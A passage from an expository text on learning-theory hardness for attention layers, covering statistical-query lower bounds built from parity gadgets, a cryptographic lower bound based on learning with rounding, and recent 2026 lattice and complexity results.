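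A parity of this size needs strongly biased inputs. At μ = 0.5 the covariance is only 0.0015, and at μ = 0.1 it is about $10^{-9}$, which would take around $10^{18}$ examples to detect. Smaller parities need less bias. Some training curricula begin with biased inputs to make the covariance large enough to detect.

A short argument by Arpe and Mossel extends this from parities to all juntas. Let $p(\mu)$ be the average output of a junta $f$ when every bit has mean μ. In terms of the Fourier coefficients for uniform inputs,

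$$p(\mu)=\sum_T\hat f(T)\,\mu^{|T|},$$

which is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. Its derivative is

$$p'(\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\mu^2}\sum_i\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(f,x_i).$$

If each individual bit has covariance 0 with the label at some value of μ, then $p'(\mu)=0$ there. Unless $f$ is constant, this can happen for at most $k-1$ values of μ. For the parity, $p(\mu)=\mu^k$, so the only such value is μ = 0, which gives the uniform distribution.

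Because there are only finitely many functions of $k$ bits, single-bit averages reveal at least one relevant bit of every nonconstant $k$-junta for all but finitely many values of μ. The learner can then split the examples by the value of that bit and repeat. The total time is polynomial in $n$, times a factor that depends on $k$ and μ. If the learner has examples from $k$ different values of μ, the averages for at least one of those values must reveal a relevant bit, whatever the nonconstant junta.

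*Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves a result of this kind for small random shifts in the input means and concludes that hard cases are rare. A large parity can still be impractical to learn after a slight shift, because the factor that depends on $k$ can be enormous, as the example with μ = 0.1 shows.

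### Correlated bits

Correlations between the relevant bits can also reveal them, even if each bit on its own is +1 exactly half the time. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, constructed such a distribution for parities of an odd number of bits. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, all the relevant bits share one random sign, and the irrelevant bits are independent.

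When an odd number of bits share a sign, their product has that sign too, so every relevant bit equals the label in the second half of the inputs. Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit has correlation ½ with the label, however large $k$ is, and each irrelevant bit has correlation 0. The first gradient step makes some units' weights on the relevant bits much larger than their other weights, and later steps combine these units into the parity.

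Daniely and Malach proved that gradient descent with exact averages learns these parities on a two-layer network, and that linear methods fail on the same distributions unless they use a number of features, or weights, exponential in $k$. Their error bound is small only when $n$ is much larger than $k^{34}$, which is already about $10^{16}$ for $k=3$.

The input distribution also depends on the hidden set $S$. The product of two relevant bits averages ½, while the product of any other pair averages 0, so a learner could identify $S$ from the inputs alone. This is impossible with independent biased bits, because the input distribution is then the same for every $S$.

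### Structure that leaves the relevant bits hidden

Structure in the data doesn't help if it involves only the irrelevant bits. If the hidden set lies within a block of uniformly random positions that are independent of all the others, finding the parity is as hard as it would be with that block alone, however structured the other positions are. A learner for the structured data could also solve the uniform problem, because one could generate the structured positions and append them to each uniform example.

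Some input distributions are of intermediate difficulty. Suppose that eight of ten relevant bits have mean 0.9 and the other two are fair coins, all independent. If a function ignores at least one fair bit, its product with the label averages 0, so no single bit detectably covaries with the label. But the product of the label and both fair bits averages $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. The learner therefore has to search through pairs of positions, which is far easier than searching through sets of ten.

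Biases or correlations that involve the relevant bits can make the same function easy to learn, even if it is hard under uniform inputs. A lower bound for uniform inputs is therefore weak evidence that learning is hard on structured data, unless the structure also leaves those bits hidden.

Other input distributions can be harder than the uniform one. Awasthi and colleagues studied networks in which at most one hidden unit is active on any input. They proved that under some input distributions, an SQ learner needs either $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ queries or an exponentially small tolerance to learn these networks, even with only about $\sqrt n$ hidden units for $n$ input bits.

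On uniform inputs, the same networks have small Fourier coefficients on large sets. The low-degree algorithm uses this by running linear regression with all products of up to $D$ bits as features, which takes about $n^D$ steps. Awasthi and colleagues proved that if the networks' weights are bounded, any fixed accuracy can be reached with $D$ at most polynomial in $\log n$. The running time then grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^{\sqrt n}$.

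## How is a parity hidden inside an attention layer?

A statistical query (SQ) learner, which sees only averages, needs a huge number of queries to learn any class of functions that contains enough parities. Chen and Li extended this barrier to attention by constructing attention layers that compute parities exactly. Their lower bound holds even for layers with two tokens, uniformly random ±1 inputs and parameters of polynomial size. To learn every such layer with $m$ heads to a small constant error, an SQ learner needs either $d^{\Omega(m)}$ queries or a tolerance of $d^{-\Omega(m)}$. Their STOC 2025 version keeps the claim that exponential dependence on the number of heads is unavoidable in the worst case.

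A network of ReLU units can compute a parity by adding up shifted absolute values, because it can compute $|z|$ exactly as the sum of one unit applied to $z$ and another applied to $-z$. Chen and Li's proof imitates this with attention heads, which is harder because softmax is smooth and an attention layer has no constant terms.

### A parity that spans two tokens

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be two strings of $d-1$ random bits, and let $S$ be a hidden set of $k$ positions. The function to hide is the product of all $2k$ bits that the two strings have in these positions. A position in $S$ contributes a factor of −1 if the strings differ there and +1 if they agree. Now define

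$$\ell=\tfrac12\sum_{i\in S}(z_{1i}-z_{2i}).$$

Each position in $S$ adds 0 to $\ell$ if the strings agree there, and +1 or −1 if they differ. So $\ell$ is odd exactly when the strings differ in an odd number of these positions, and the parity equals $(-1)^\ell$. For example, if $S$ has three positions and the strings agree in the first, have the values (+1, −1) in the second and have the values (−1, +1) in the third, then $\ell=0+1-1=0$ and the parity is +1.

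The parity therefore depends on the input only through one weighted sum. It is an even function of that sum, because $\ell$ and $-\ell$ give the same value.

Spreading the parity over two strings doesn't make it easier to find. Given an ordinary sparse-parity example with $d-1$ input bits $u_i$, one can draw $z_1$ at random and set $z_{2i}=u_iz_{1i}$. Both strings are then uniformly random and independent, and multiplying them position by position recovers the original bits. A learner for the two-string problem would therefore also solve the ordinary one, which has $\binom{d-1}{k}$ candidate sets.

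### Two heads that compute almost an absolute value

Chen and Li put a random bit in front of each string, so the tokens are $x_1=(a_1,z_1)$ and $x_2=(a_2,z_2)$. If a head's attention matrix $\Theta$ has a vector $w$ with $d$ entries as its first row and zeros everywhere else, the score of token $r$ with token $b$ is $a_r(w\cdot x_b)$.

With only two tokens, the softmax weights depend only on the difference between two scores. Token $r$ gives $x_1$ the weight $\sigma(a_ru)$, where

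$$u=w\cdot(x_1-x_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and gives $x_2$ the rest. Let the projection matrix $W$ have $w$ as its first column and zeros everywhere else. The head's first output entry for token $r$ is then $w\cdot x_2+\sigma(a_ru)\,u$, and its other entries are 0.

Now add a second head with $-\Theta$ and $-W$. Its weights are reversed and its output is subtracted, so the term $w\cdot x_2$ cancels. What remains is

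$$u\,\big(\sigma(a_ru)-\sigma(-a_ru)\big)=a_r\,\varphi(u),\qquad \varphi(z)=z\tanh(z/2).$$

The function $\varphi$ is a smooth version of the absolute value, with $\varphi(0)=0$. The gap $|z|-\varphi(z)$ equals $2|z|/(e^{|z|}+1)$, which is never more than 0.56 and is below 0.001 at $z=10$.

### Where the shift comes from

A single absolute value has only one kink, at 0, and a parity needs kinks in many places. The extra bits make it possible to move the kink. Let $w$ have the entry $\rho/2$ at every position in $S$, the entry $\rho\tau/2$ at the extra bit, and 0 elsewhere, where $\rho$ is a large scale factor and $\tau$ is the desired shift. Then

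$$u=\rho\left(\ell+\tau\,\frac{a_1-a_2}{2}\right).$$

This is $\rho(\ell+\tau)$ if $(a_1,a_2)=(1,-1)$ and $\rho(\ell-\tau)$ if $(a_1,a_2)=(-1,1)$. The lower bound is for uniformly random inputs, so the construction can't fix the extra bits at 1 and −1 and has to work for whatever values they take.

Chen and Li therefore add a second pair of heads with $-\tau$ in place of $\tau$. One pair now supplies the shift in one direction and the other pair supplies it in the opposite direction, whichever way round the extra bits are. After dividing the projection matrices by $\rho$, the four heads output approximately

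$$a_r\big(|\ell+\tau|+|\ell-\tau|\big)\ \text{ if } a_1\ne a_2,\qquad 2a_r|\ell|\ \text{ if } a_1=a_2.$$

Chen and Li call such a group of four heads a gadget. For odd functions of $\ell$, they subtract the second pair instead of adding it.

The factor $a_r$ is also needed because no attention layer of this form can output the parity alone. Flipping the sign of every input leaves the scores unchanged, since each is a product of two tokens, but it flips the sign of the weighted averages and therefore of the output. The parity of $2k$ bits stays the same when all of them flip, but its product with $a_r$ changes sign, as the output must.

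### The smallest case

Suppose $S$ contains a single position, so that $\ell$ is −1, 0 or 1 and the parity is the product of two bits. In the limit where $\varphi(z)$ equals $|z|$, the function

$$1.5\big(|\ell+1|+|\ell-1|\big)-0.5\big(|\ell+2|+|\ell-2|\big)-2|\ell|$$

equals 1 at $\ell=0$ and −1 at $\ell=\pm1$, as the parity should. The last term is −1 times the pair $|\ell+0|+|\ell-0|$, so the function uses three gadgets, with shifts 1, 2 and 0 and coefficients 1.5, −0.5 and −1. That makes 12 heads.

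The coefficients add up to 0. When the extra bits are equal, every gadget outputs the same multiple of $|\ell|$, so the three contributions cancel. The table shows each gadget's contribution to the output, leaving out the factor $a_r$:

| Extra bits | $\ell$ | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Different | ±1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
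| Equal | ±1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

For example, if the tokens are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the extra bits differ and so do the second bits, which makes the total −1. The layer outputs −1 for the first token and +1 for the second.

### Larger parities

For a larger hidden set, the graph of the parity against $\ell$ is a longer zigzag. It alternates between −1 and 1 at consecutive whole numbers, so its slope is 2 or −2 and changes by 4 at each whole number. A term $c\,|\ell-j|$ changes the slope only at $\ell=j$, by $2c$. So the zigzag needs a term at every whole number $j$ from $-(k-1)$ to $k-1$, with $c=-2$ for even $j$ and $c=2$ for odd $j$. Two more pairs of terms, at $\pm k$ and $\pm(k+1)$, set the height of the graph and make the coefficients add up to 0.

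For $k=3$, the gadgets with shifts 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have coefficients −1, 2, −2, 1.5 and −0.5. In general, the parity takes $k+2$ gadgets, or $4k+8$ heads. Chen and Li's recipe uses a separate gadget for each positive and negative shift, so a parity takes $8k+8$ heads. Their interpolation lemma covers any even or odd function of $\ell$ and allows the positions to have different whole-number weights, which they need for the cryptographic half of the lower bound.

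### Making the output exact

So far the output is only approximately ±1, because $\varphi$ only approximates an absolute value. With $\rho=10$ and the coefficients from the smallest case, the layer outputs 0.99973 instead of 1. Changing the coefficients to about 1.50036, −0.50011 and −1.00025 corrects the error and keeps their sum at 0.

Chen and Li prove that such a correction always exists. Finding the coefficients means solving a system of linear equations, with one equation for each value of $\ell$ and one that sets the sum to 0. If $\varphi$ were exactly $|z|$, the entries of the system's matrix would essentially be the distances $|i-j|$ between whole numbers. Graham and Lovász's 1978 formula for the inverse of this matrix shows that small changes to the matrix change the solution only slightly. Replacing $|z|$ by $\varphi$ changes each entry by an amount that shrinks exponentially in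 $\rho$, so a scale $\rho$ that grows like the logarithm of the range of $\ell$ is enough for an exact solution with moderate parameters. For $k=10$ and $\rho=10$, no entry of an attention matrix is larger than 55.

An approximate parity would not be enough for the proof, because of an obstacle that Chen, Gollakota and colleagues explain in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022). Vempala and Wilmes had proved a result that rules out lower bounds for general statistical queries for every family of real-valued functions that meets a simple condition. Earlier bounds for ReLU networks therefore covered only correlational queries or labels with adversarial noise.

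If the attention layer has a small imperfection, real-valued labels can reveal the secret set $S$. Suppose $k=10$ and the coefficients add up to 0.001 instead of 0. Then, whenever the extra bits are equal, the first token's label is about $\pm0.002|\ell|$ instead of 0, and a statistical query can magnify it by any factor. The more often the strings differ within $S$, the larger $|\ell|$ tends to be, so the product $z_{1i}z_{2i}$ has a correlation of about −0.07 with the size of the label for each relevant position and 0 for every other position. Tens of thousands of examples would be enough to find $S$, however small the imperfection, as long as the labels are exact.

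### From parity examples to attention examples

Chen and Li's reduction converts an example $(z_1,z_2)$ with parity label $y$ as follows:

1. Draw two random bits $a_1$ and $a_2$ and put them in front of the strings.
2. If $a_1=a_2$, label the new input with a table of zeros.
3. If $a_1\ne a_2$, set the first output entry of each token $r$ to $a_ry$ and all other entries to 0.

These steps don't require knowing $S$. The new input is uniformly random, and its label is exactly the output of the attention layer constructed above.

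A statistical query about the new examples can be converted into one about the original examples. The query is a function of the new input and its label. Averaging this function over the four choices of $a_1$ and $a_2$ gives a function of the original input and $y$, which the parity oracle can answer with the same tolerance. So an SQ learner for attention also works as an SQ learner for parities, with the same number of queries.

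The last step turns the attention learner's hypothesis $\widehat F$ into a prediction of the parity. For a new pair of strings, we evaluate $\widehat F$ once with $(a_1,a_2)=(1,-1)$ and once with $(-1,1)$. The first token's label should be $y$ in the first case and $-y$ in the second, so we flip the sign of the second output and average the two. Since the extra bits differ on half of all inputs, the squared error of this average is at most twice that of $\widehat F$.

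A hypothesis that always outputs 0 has an error of 1. If the learner reduces the error to 0.05, the sign of the averaged answer gives the wrong parity on at most 10% of inputs, because each wrong sign contributes at least 1 to the squared error. Predicting a hidden parity with this accuracy takes about $\tau^2\binom{d-1}{k}$ queries. Chen and Li cite Szörényi for this step.

The table gives the resulting bounds for tokens of dimension $d=101$ and a tolerance of 0.001.

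| Size $k$ of $S$ | Heads, $4k+8$ | Candidate sets | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 100 | no restriction |
| 3 | 20 | 161,700 | no restriction |
| 5 | 28 | $7.5\times10^7$ | 75 |
| 10 | 48 | $1.7\times10^{13}$ | $1.7\times10^7$ |
| 20 | 88 | $5.4\times10^{20}$ | $5.4\times10^{14}$ |

The general statement follows from the same count. There are $M \ge ((d-1)/k)^k$ candidate sets, where $k$ is about a quarter of the number of heads $m$, so $M = d^{\Omega(m)}$ as long as $m$ is much smaller than $d$. A learner must therefore either make about $M^{1/3} = d^{\Omega(m)}$ queries or use a tolerance below $M^{-1/3} = d^{-\Omega(m)}$.

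### Gaussian elimination solves these instances

The hard layers are hard only for learners restricted to averages. A learner that sees individual examples can discard the ones whose extra bits are equal and multiply the first token's label by $a_1$ in the rest. The results are noiseless parity labels, from which Gaussian elimination finds $S$. For $d=101$, the whole procedure needs slightly more than 200 examples and about a million simple steps, even for the 88-head layer in the table.

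Chen and Li point this out but argue that the bound is still informative, because no method that uses only averages, such as gradient descent with noisy gradients, can learn all attention layers with $m$ heads in fewer than about $d^{\Omega(m)}$ steps. The cryptographic half of their lower bound also covers learners that use individual examples.

### The hard layers are unusual

In the hard layers, every head has a partner with exactly the opposite matrices, and each attention matrix has only one nonzero row. Chen and Li's own learning algorithm instead requires attention matrices that are almost orthogonal to one another and have a substantial effective rank, meaning that no single direction dominates them. The algorithm also begins by estimating the sum of the projection matrices, which is 0 in the hard layers because the partners cancel.

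This cancellation must be exact. If training or random initialisation produced a layer with roughly these matrices, its outputs would generally not be exact parities, and a learner might be able to use the deviations. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect hardness for a typical layer, let alone one trained on text.

The hard layers' attention matrices have rank 1, so they meet the rank limit of $d/m$ in practical attention whenever the number of heads $m$ is at most the number of token entries $d$. The lower bound therefore doesn't depend on the wider class of layers that Chen and Li study.

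Softmax, however, is essential. Yau and colleagues proved that layers with linear attention, which omits softmax, are learnable in polynomial time. Each output of such a layer is a polynomial of degree three in the input entries, so on ±1 inputs it is a weighted sum of parities of at most three bits, regardless of the number of heads.

### More heads for larger parities

The number of heads in the construction grows in proportion to $k$. Other work suggests that similar growth is unavoidable when attention computes a parity on its own. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) establishes an exact hierarchy of functions by the number of heads that a single layer needs, with parity as a hard case. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) studies a layer whose output goes through a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials).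 The number of heads times the degree of this function must grow in proportion to the length of the input, even if the layer only has to get the sign of the parity right. Chen and Li's input always has two tokens and only the tokens get longer, so this result doesn't settle how many heads their layers need.

The same work notes that one head is enough if a sufficiently large ReLU network processes its output. The head can count bits by averaging, and the ReLU network can supply the zigzag function that turns the count into a parity. In that case, however, the hardness comes from the ReLU network, so it is little evidence that attention itself is hard to learn.

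### Chosen inputs and the case of one head

The difficulty also depends on the learner receiving random examples. With value queries, a learner could set the extra bits of the hard layer to 1 and −1 and then find $S$ in $d$ queries by flipping single bits of $z_1$, as with an ordinary parity.

*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a method for general attention layers. It recovers the heads from the output for the last token alone, after merging heads with the same attention matrix and dropping any that cancel. With $m$ heads it uses $4md^2-2m+1$ queries, about two million for $d=101$ and $m=48$. This number grows only linearly with $m$, whereas the bound for statistical queries grows exponentially. But the method assumes exact outputs and exact arithmetic, and it uses inputs with arbitrary real entries and up to $2m+1$ tokens. When the outputs are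 slightly inaccurate, the error in the recovered matrices can be much larger for some layers than for others.

A single head is even easier to recover. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) do so with about $d^2$ value queries, again using only the output for the last token. When an input has one token, that token has weight 1, so $d$ such inputs are enough to determine how the head transforms a token. With two tokens, the softmax weight is $\sigma$ of a linear function of the attention matrix, as in Chen and Li's gadget. The learner computes the weight from the output, inverts $\sigma$, and obtains one linear equation in the matrix's unknown entries.

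Chen and Li's lower bound gives no evidence that a single head is hard to learn from random examples. The construction above uses 12 heads even for the parity of two bits, and there are so few candidate pairs that the learner can test each one. There is also no general guarantee that a single head is easy to learn. Chen and Li leave open the broadest conditions under which it can be learned in polynomial time.

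## Is attention still hard to learn for algorithms that are not limited to averages?

Gaussian elimination quickly finds the hidden set in Chen and Li's parity layers. A hardness result that covers every fast algorithm must therefore use a function that elimination cannot learn either. Adding noise to a parity would stop elimination from working, but the labels in this learning problem are exact, so Chen and Li use a noiseless problem from cryptography.

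### Learning with rounding

In learning with rounding (LWR), the secret $w$ is a list of $n$ whole numbers from 0 to $q-1$. Each example contains a random list $x$ of the same kind. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives $w\cdot x$. Only the remainder of this sum after division by $q$ matters, and the label is a rounded version of that remainder. With two output values, the label is

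$$y=\left\lfloor\tfrac2q\,(w\cdot x\bmod q)\right\rceil\bmod 2,$$

where the brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves going up.

For $q=8$, the remainders 2, 3, 4 and 5 have label 1, and the remainders 6, 7, 0 and 1 have label 0. Suppose the secret is $w=(3,5)$. The input $x=(1,2)$ gives 3 + 10 = 13, which leaves remainder 5 and has label 1. The input $x=(2,7)$ gives 6 + 35 = 41, which leaves remainder 1 and has label 0. The LWR problem is to distinguish such labels from coin tosses.

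If the labels were the remainders themselves, each example would give a linear equation modulo 8, and elimination would find $w$. A rounded label only narrows the remainder down to four values, and the uncertainty grows as equations are added together. If two labels are both 1, the sum of their remainders can be anything from 4 to 10, so modulo 8 the only value it can't take is 3. When eight equations are added, each possible remainder has a probability between 11.7% and 13.3%, compared with 12.5% for a uniformly random remainder. With 50 equations, the probabilities differ from 12.5% by about $10^{-10}$. Elimination with $n=100$ typically needs sums of at least 50 equations, and it also multiplies equations by constants, which scatters the possible values further.

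A parity is the special case $q=2$, where rounding loses nothing.

The modulus $q$ has to grow with $n$, because a different use of linear algebra solves the problem in polynomial time when $q$ is fixed. For $q=8$, each label is a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most 4 in the bits of the secret. A learner can treat each product of up to four secret bits as a separate unknown and solve a linear system, which has fewer than five million unknowns when $n=100$. In general the degree can be as high as $q/2$, so the number of unknowns grows roughly like $n^{q/2}$, which is not polynomial when $q$ grows with $n$.

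LWR is a problem from lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. For a given set of inputs, the possible lists of unrounded inner products form such a grid, and the labels give a point near the correct one. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the nearest grid point in many dimensions.

### Writing the rounding function as a bit count

The attention construction for parities depends on its two strings $z_1$ and $z_2$ only through a sum over positions. It also works when each position has a whole-number weight $c_i$:

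$$\ell=\tfrac12\sum_i c_i\,(z_{1i}-z_{2i}).$$

To bring LWR into this form, Chen and Li use secrets whose second half is the negative of the first half, $w=(u,-u)$. Splitting the input into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$ then gives

$$w\cdot x=u\cdot(x_1-x_2)\pmod q.$$

The strings $z_1$ and $z_2$ are $x_1$ and $x_2$ written in binary, with +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. A bit with place value $2^i$ in entry $j$ gets the weight $2^iu_j$, reduced modulo $q$.

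Take a single entry with $u=3$ and $q=8$. The bits worth 1, 2 and 4 have weights 3, 6 and 12, which equal 3, −2 and 4 modulo 8. Let $x_1=5$ (101 in binary) and $x_2=3$ (011). The strings agree in the last bit and differ in the other two, so $\ell=0+2+4=6$. This matches the direct calculation, 3·(5 − 3) = 6, and the label is 0.

The label is therefore a function $h(\ell)$ that switches between two values every $q/2$ steps, and groups of attention heads can reproduce it exactly. If $q$ is a power of two, random numbers modulo $q$ have uniformly random bits, so the inputs also have the required distribution.

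One detail of the published proof needs correcting. The function $h$ is neither even nor odd. For $q=8$, for example, the values 3 and −3 have the same label, but 2 and −2 have different ones. The layer therefore needs some heads for the even part of $h$ and others for the odd part. With the labels written as ±1, Chen and Li give token $r$ the label $a_ry$ whenever the extra bits $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ. No attention layer can produce these labels for an odd function, because negating all the inputs negates the layer's output but leaves $a_ry$ unchanged. Negating both strings whenever $a_1=-1$ and $a_2=1$ fixes this. The inputs stay uniformly random, and an attention layer can then produce the labels.

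### The cryptographic lower bound

Chen and Li conclude that if a variant of LWR is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all attention layers with polynomially many heads. The result holds for the same inputs, parameter sizes and target error as the statistical query (SQ) bound.

An attacker could use a fast learner for attention to break LWR. The attacker converts the LWR examples into attention examples, trains the learner on some of them, and tests its hypothesis on the rest. If a secret produced the labels, the error is small, say 0.05. If the labels are coin tosses, the average error is at least 1, because half of the examples have two unpredictable output entries of ±1. A few hundred test examples are enough to distinguish the two cases. Because the secret is random, the assumption that LWR is hard also rules out a fast learner that succeeds on only a tenth of these layers.

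A polynomial number of heads can be very large. For a secret with 512 entries and $q=4{,}096$, each token has 3,073 entries, and Chen and Li's formula gives about 50 million heads for the even part of $h$ and about 50 million more for the odd part.

This is far more heads than token entries, whereas the matrices in practical attention allow at most $d$ heads. But one can pad every token with random entries that the layer ignores, until $d$ is as large as any chosen power of $m$. The bound therefore still applies when $m$ is only $d^{0.1}$, for example, but not when the number of heads stays fixed as $d$ grows.

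### Is the leakage assumption necessary?

In a secret of the form $(u,-u)$, the first half determines the second. Chen and Li therefore assume that LWR stays hard when part of the secret leaks. Their conjecture allows a leak of $n/2$ bits, but their proof requires LWR to stay hard under a larger leak. A secret with $n$ entries contains $n\log_2q$ bits of information, and knowing that it has the form $(u,-u)$ reveals half of them. In the example above, the conjecture covers a leak of 256 bits, but the proof requires it to cover 3,072 of the 6,144 bits.

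A large enough leak can make the problem easy even when $n$ bits of the secret remain unknown. If an attacker knew that every entry of the secret was either 0 or $q/2$, the labels would be parities and elimination would solve the problem. Chen and Li cite a proof by Alwen and others that LWR with leakage is hard when $q$ grows faster than any polynomial. That proof doesn't help here, because the number of heads grows in proportion to $q$.

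In fact the lower bound needs no leakage assumption at all, although Chen and Li don't point this out. Take an ordinary LWR example $(x,y)$ with a secret $u$ that has $n/2$ entries. Draw a random list $x_2$ and set

$$x_1=x+x_2\pmod q.$$

Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniformly random, and $u\cdot(x_1-x_2)=u\cdot x$ modulo $q$. So $y$ is also the correct label of $(x_1,x_2)$ for the secret $(u,-u)$. For example, let $u=(3,5)$, $x=(1,2)$ and $q=8$. If $x_2=(6,3)$, then $x_1=(7,5)$. Modulo 8, the inner products of $u$ with $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 6 and 1, and their difference is 5, which equals $u\cdot x$.

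If the original labels are coin tosses, the new ones are too. Any algorithm that solves LWR for secrets of the form $(u,-u)$ therefore also solves ordinary LWR with a secret half as long. The lower bound follows from the standard assumption that ordinary LWR with two output values is hard for some polynomially large $q$, as long as $q$ is a power of two.

### Comparison with the statistical query bound

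The two lower bounds use almost the same layers, but they differ in what they cover:

| | Parity layers | Rounding layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learners covered | those that use only averages | all polynomial-time algorithms |
| Unproved assumption | none | LWR is hard |
| Number of heads $m$ | any number much smaller than $d$ | at least a fixed power of $d$ |
| Conclusion | $d^{\Omega(m)}$ queries or tolerance $d^{-\Omega(m)}$ | no polynomial running time |

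The cryptographic bound doesn't specify how the exponent of the running time depends on $m$. It is compatible with an algorithm that runs in time $d^{O(\log m)}$, or with one that takes polynomial time for every fixed number of heads. Only the SQ bound supports the claim that the running time is exponential in the number of heads, and it doesn't apply to learners that use individual examples. The stronger assumption that LWR takes time exponential in $n$ would narrow this gap, because learning the rounding layers would then take time exponential in some power of $m$.

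### Earlier results for feed-forward networks

Theorists had already proved both kinds of bound for feed-forward networks. Song and others (2017) gave an SQ lower bound for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units. Goel and others (2020) proved that algorithms limited to correlational queries can't efficiently learn networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on Gaussian inputs, even without noise. Daniely and Vardi (2021) proved a bound for all polynomial-time algorithms, but it applies to networks with three hidden layers and assumes that certain very simple functions can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random.

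The closest precedent for the attention result is the 2022 work by Chen and colleagues on networks with two hidden layers. It proved one lower bound for general statistical query algorithms and another for all polynomial-time algorithms, the latter assuming that learning with rounding (LWR) is hard. Since its inputs are Gaussian, the network has to convert them into something close to bits before it can compute the hard function. The attention result doesn't need this step because its inputs are already bits.

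*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that networks with a single hidden layer are hard to learn, under another lattice assumption. Its labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise, so the result doesn't establish that these networks are hard to learn from exact labels. The attention result is stronger in this respect, because it shows that a single attention layer is hard to learn even from exact labels.

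### How far can the assumption be trusted?

Nobody has proved that LWR is hard, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP. Its closest relative is learning with errors (LWE), in which the labels are inner products modulo $q$ with small random errors instead of rounding. Chen and Li note that no one has yet found a direct reduction from LWE to LWR for a polynomially large $q$. The main evidence that LWR is hard at these moduli is therefore that researchers have tried and failed to break it and similar problems.

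Some lattice systems have been broken without solving these problems. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes how AI agents broke eight published constructions, including one based on a structured form of LWR. All the failures came from how the designers had used the underlying assumptions, and none refuted an assumption.

The most serious recent result concerns structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make cryptography faster. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, only slightly more than polynomial, where $n$ is the size of each structured component. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm offers a gain only for components much larger than those in current standards, which have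 sizes 256, 512 or 1,024. For the smallest parameters in two of these standards, the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers.

This attack does not affect the attention result, because the inputs in Chen and Li's LWR problem are independent random lists with no algebraic pattern to exploit. A quantum algorithm also wouldn't directly give an ordinary computer a fast learner. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, adds that three other papers in the same release strengthened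 confidence in those systems.

Earlier in 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three researchers showed in August that the algorithm itself can't work, so the proof can't be fixed.

*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) makes some progress on unstructured lattices, with a classical algorithm that takes time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$. For $n=1{,}000$, $\ln\ln n$ is only 1.9, so this is still far from polynomial. When $q$ is polynomial, the algorithm also requires errors much smaller than any fixed power of $n$. Rounding to two values introduces far larger errors, since it can shift the remainder by as much as $q/4$.

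Several other long-standing hypotheses, however, were refuted in October 2026. One stated that no algorithm can solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero, in substantially fewer than $n^2$ steps. Another stated that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ points takes about $n^3$ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with algorithms whose exponents are below 2 for 3SUM and below 3 for shortest routes. Such a refutation needn't make a practical difference. An exponent of 1.999 would be enough to refute the 3SUM hypothesis, but for a list of a billion numbers it would save only about 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

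Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which deciding whether certain logical formulas have a solution takes exponential time. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, helped check the result and rewrite it in a readable form. The new algorithm is slightly faster than exponential, but Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

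This result also has consequences for lattices. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to work out how the new algorithm can attack structured LWE whose secret consists of 0s and 1s. The attack takes time $2^{O(N/\sqrt{\log N})}$, where $N$ is the size of the problem written as a network of logical constraints. This is again slightly less than exponential, but the attack is not practical.

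These refutations weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it for decades. But the refuted hypotheses were more precise than the LWR assumption. Any exponent below 2 was enough to refute the 3SUM hypothesis, and any algorithm faster than exponential would have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Refuting the LWR assumption, which the attention result depends on, would require a polynomial-time algorithm for LWR, and the best known attacks on unstructured lattices are far from polynomial time.

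## When can attention be learned efficiently?

Chen and Li's algorithm learns softmax attention from uniformly random ±1 inputs if the layer's matrices meet a list of non-degeneracy conditions. The layers in both lower bounds violate these conditions.

### Which layers the algorithm covers

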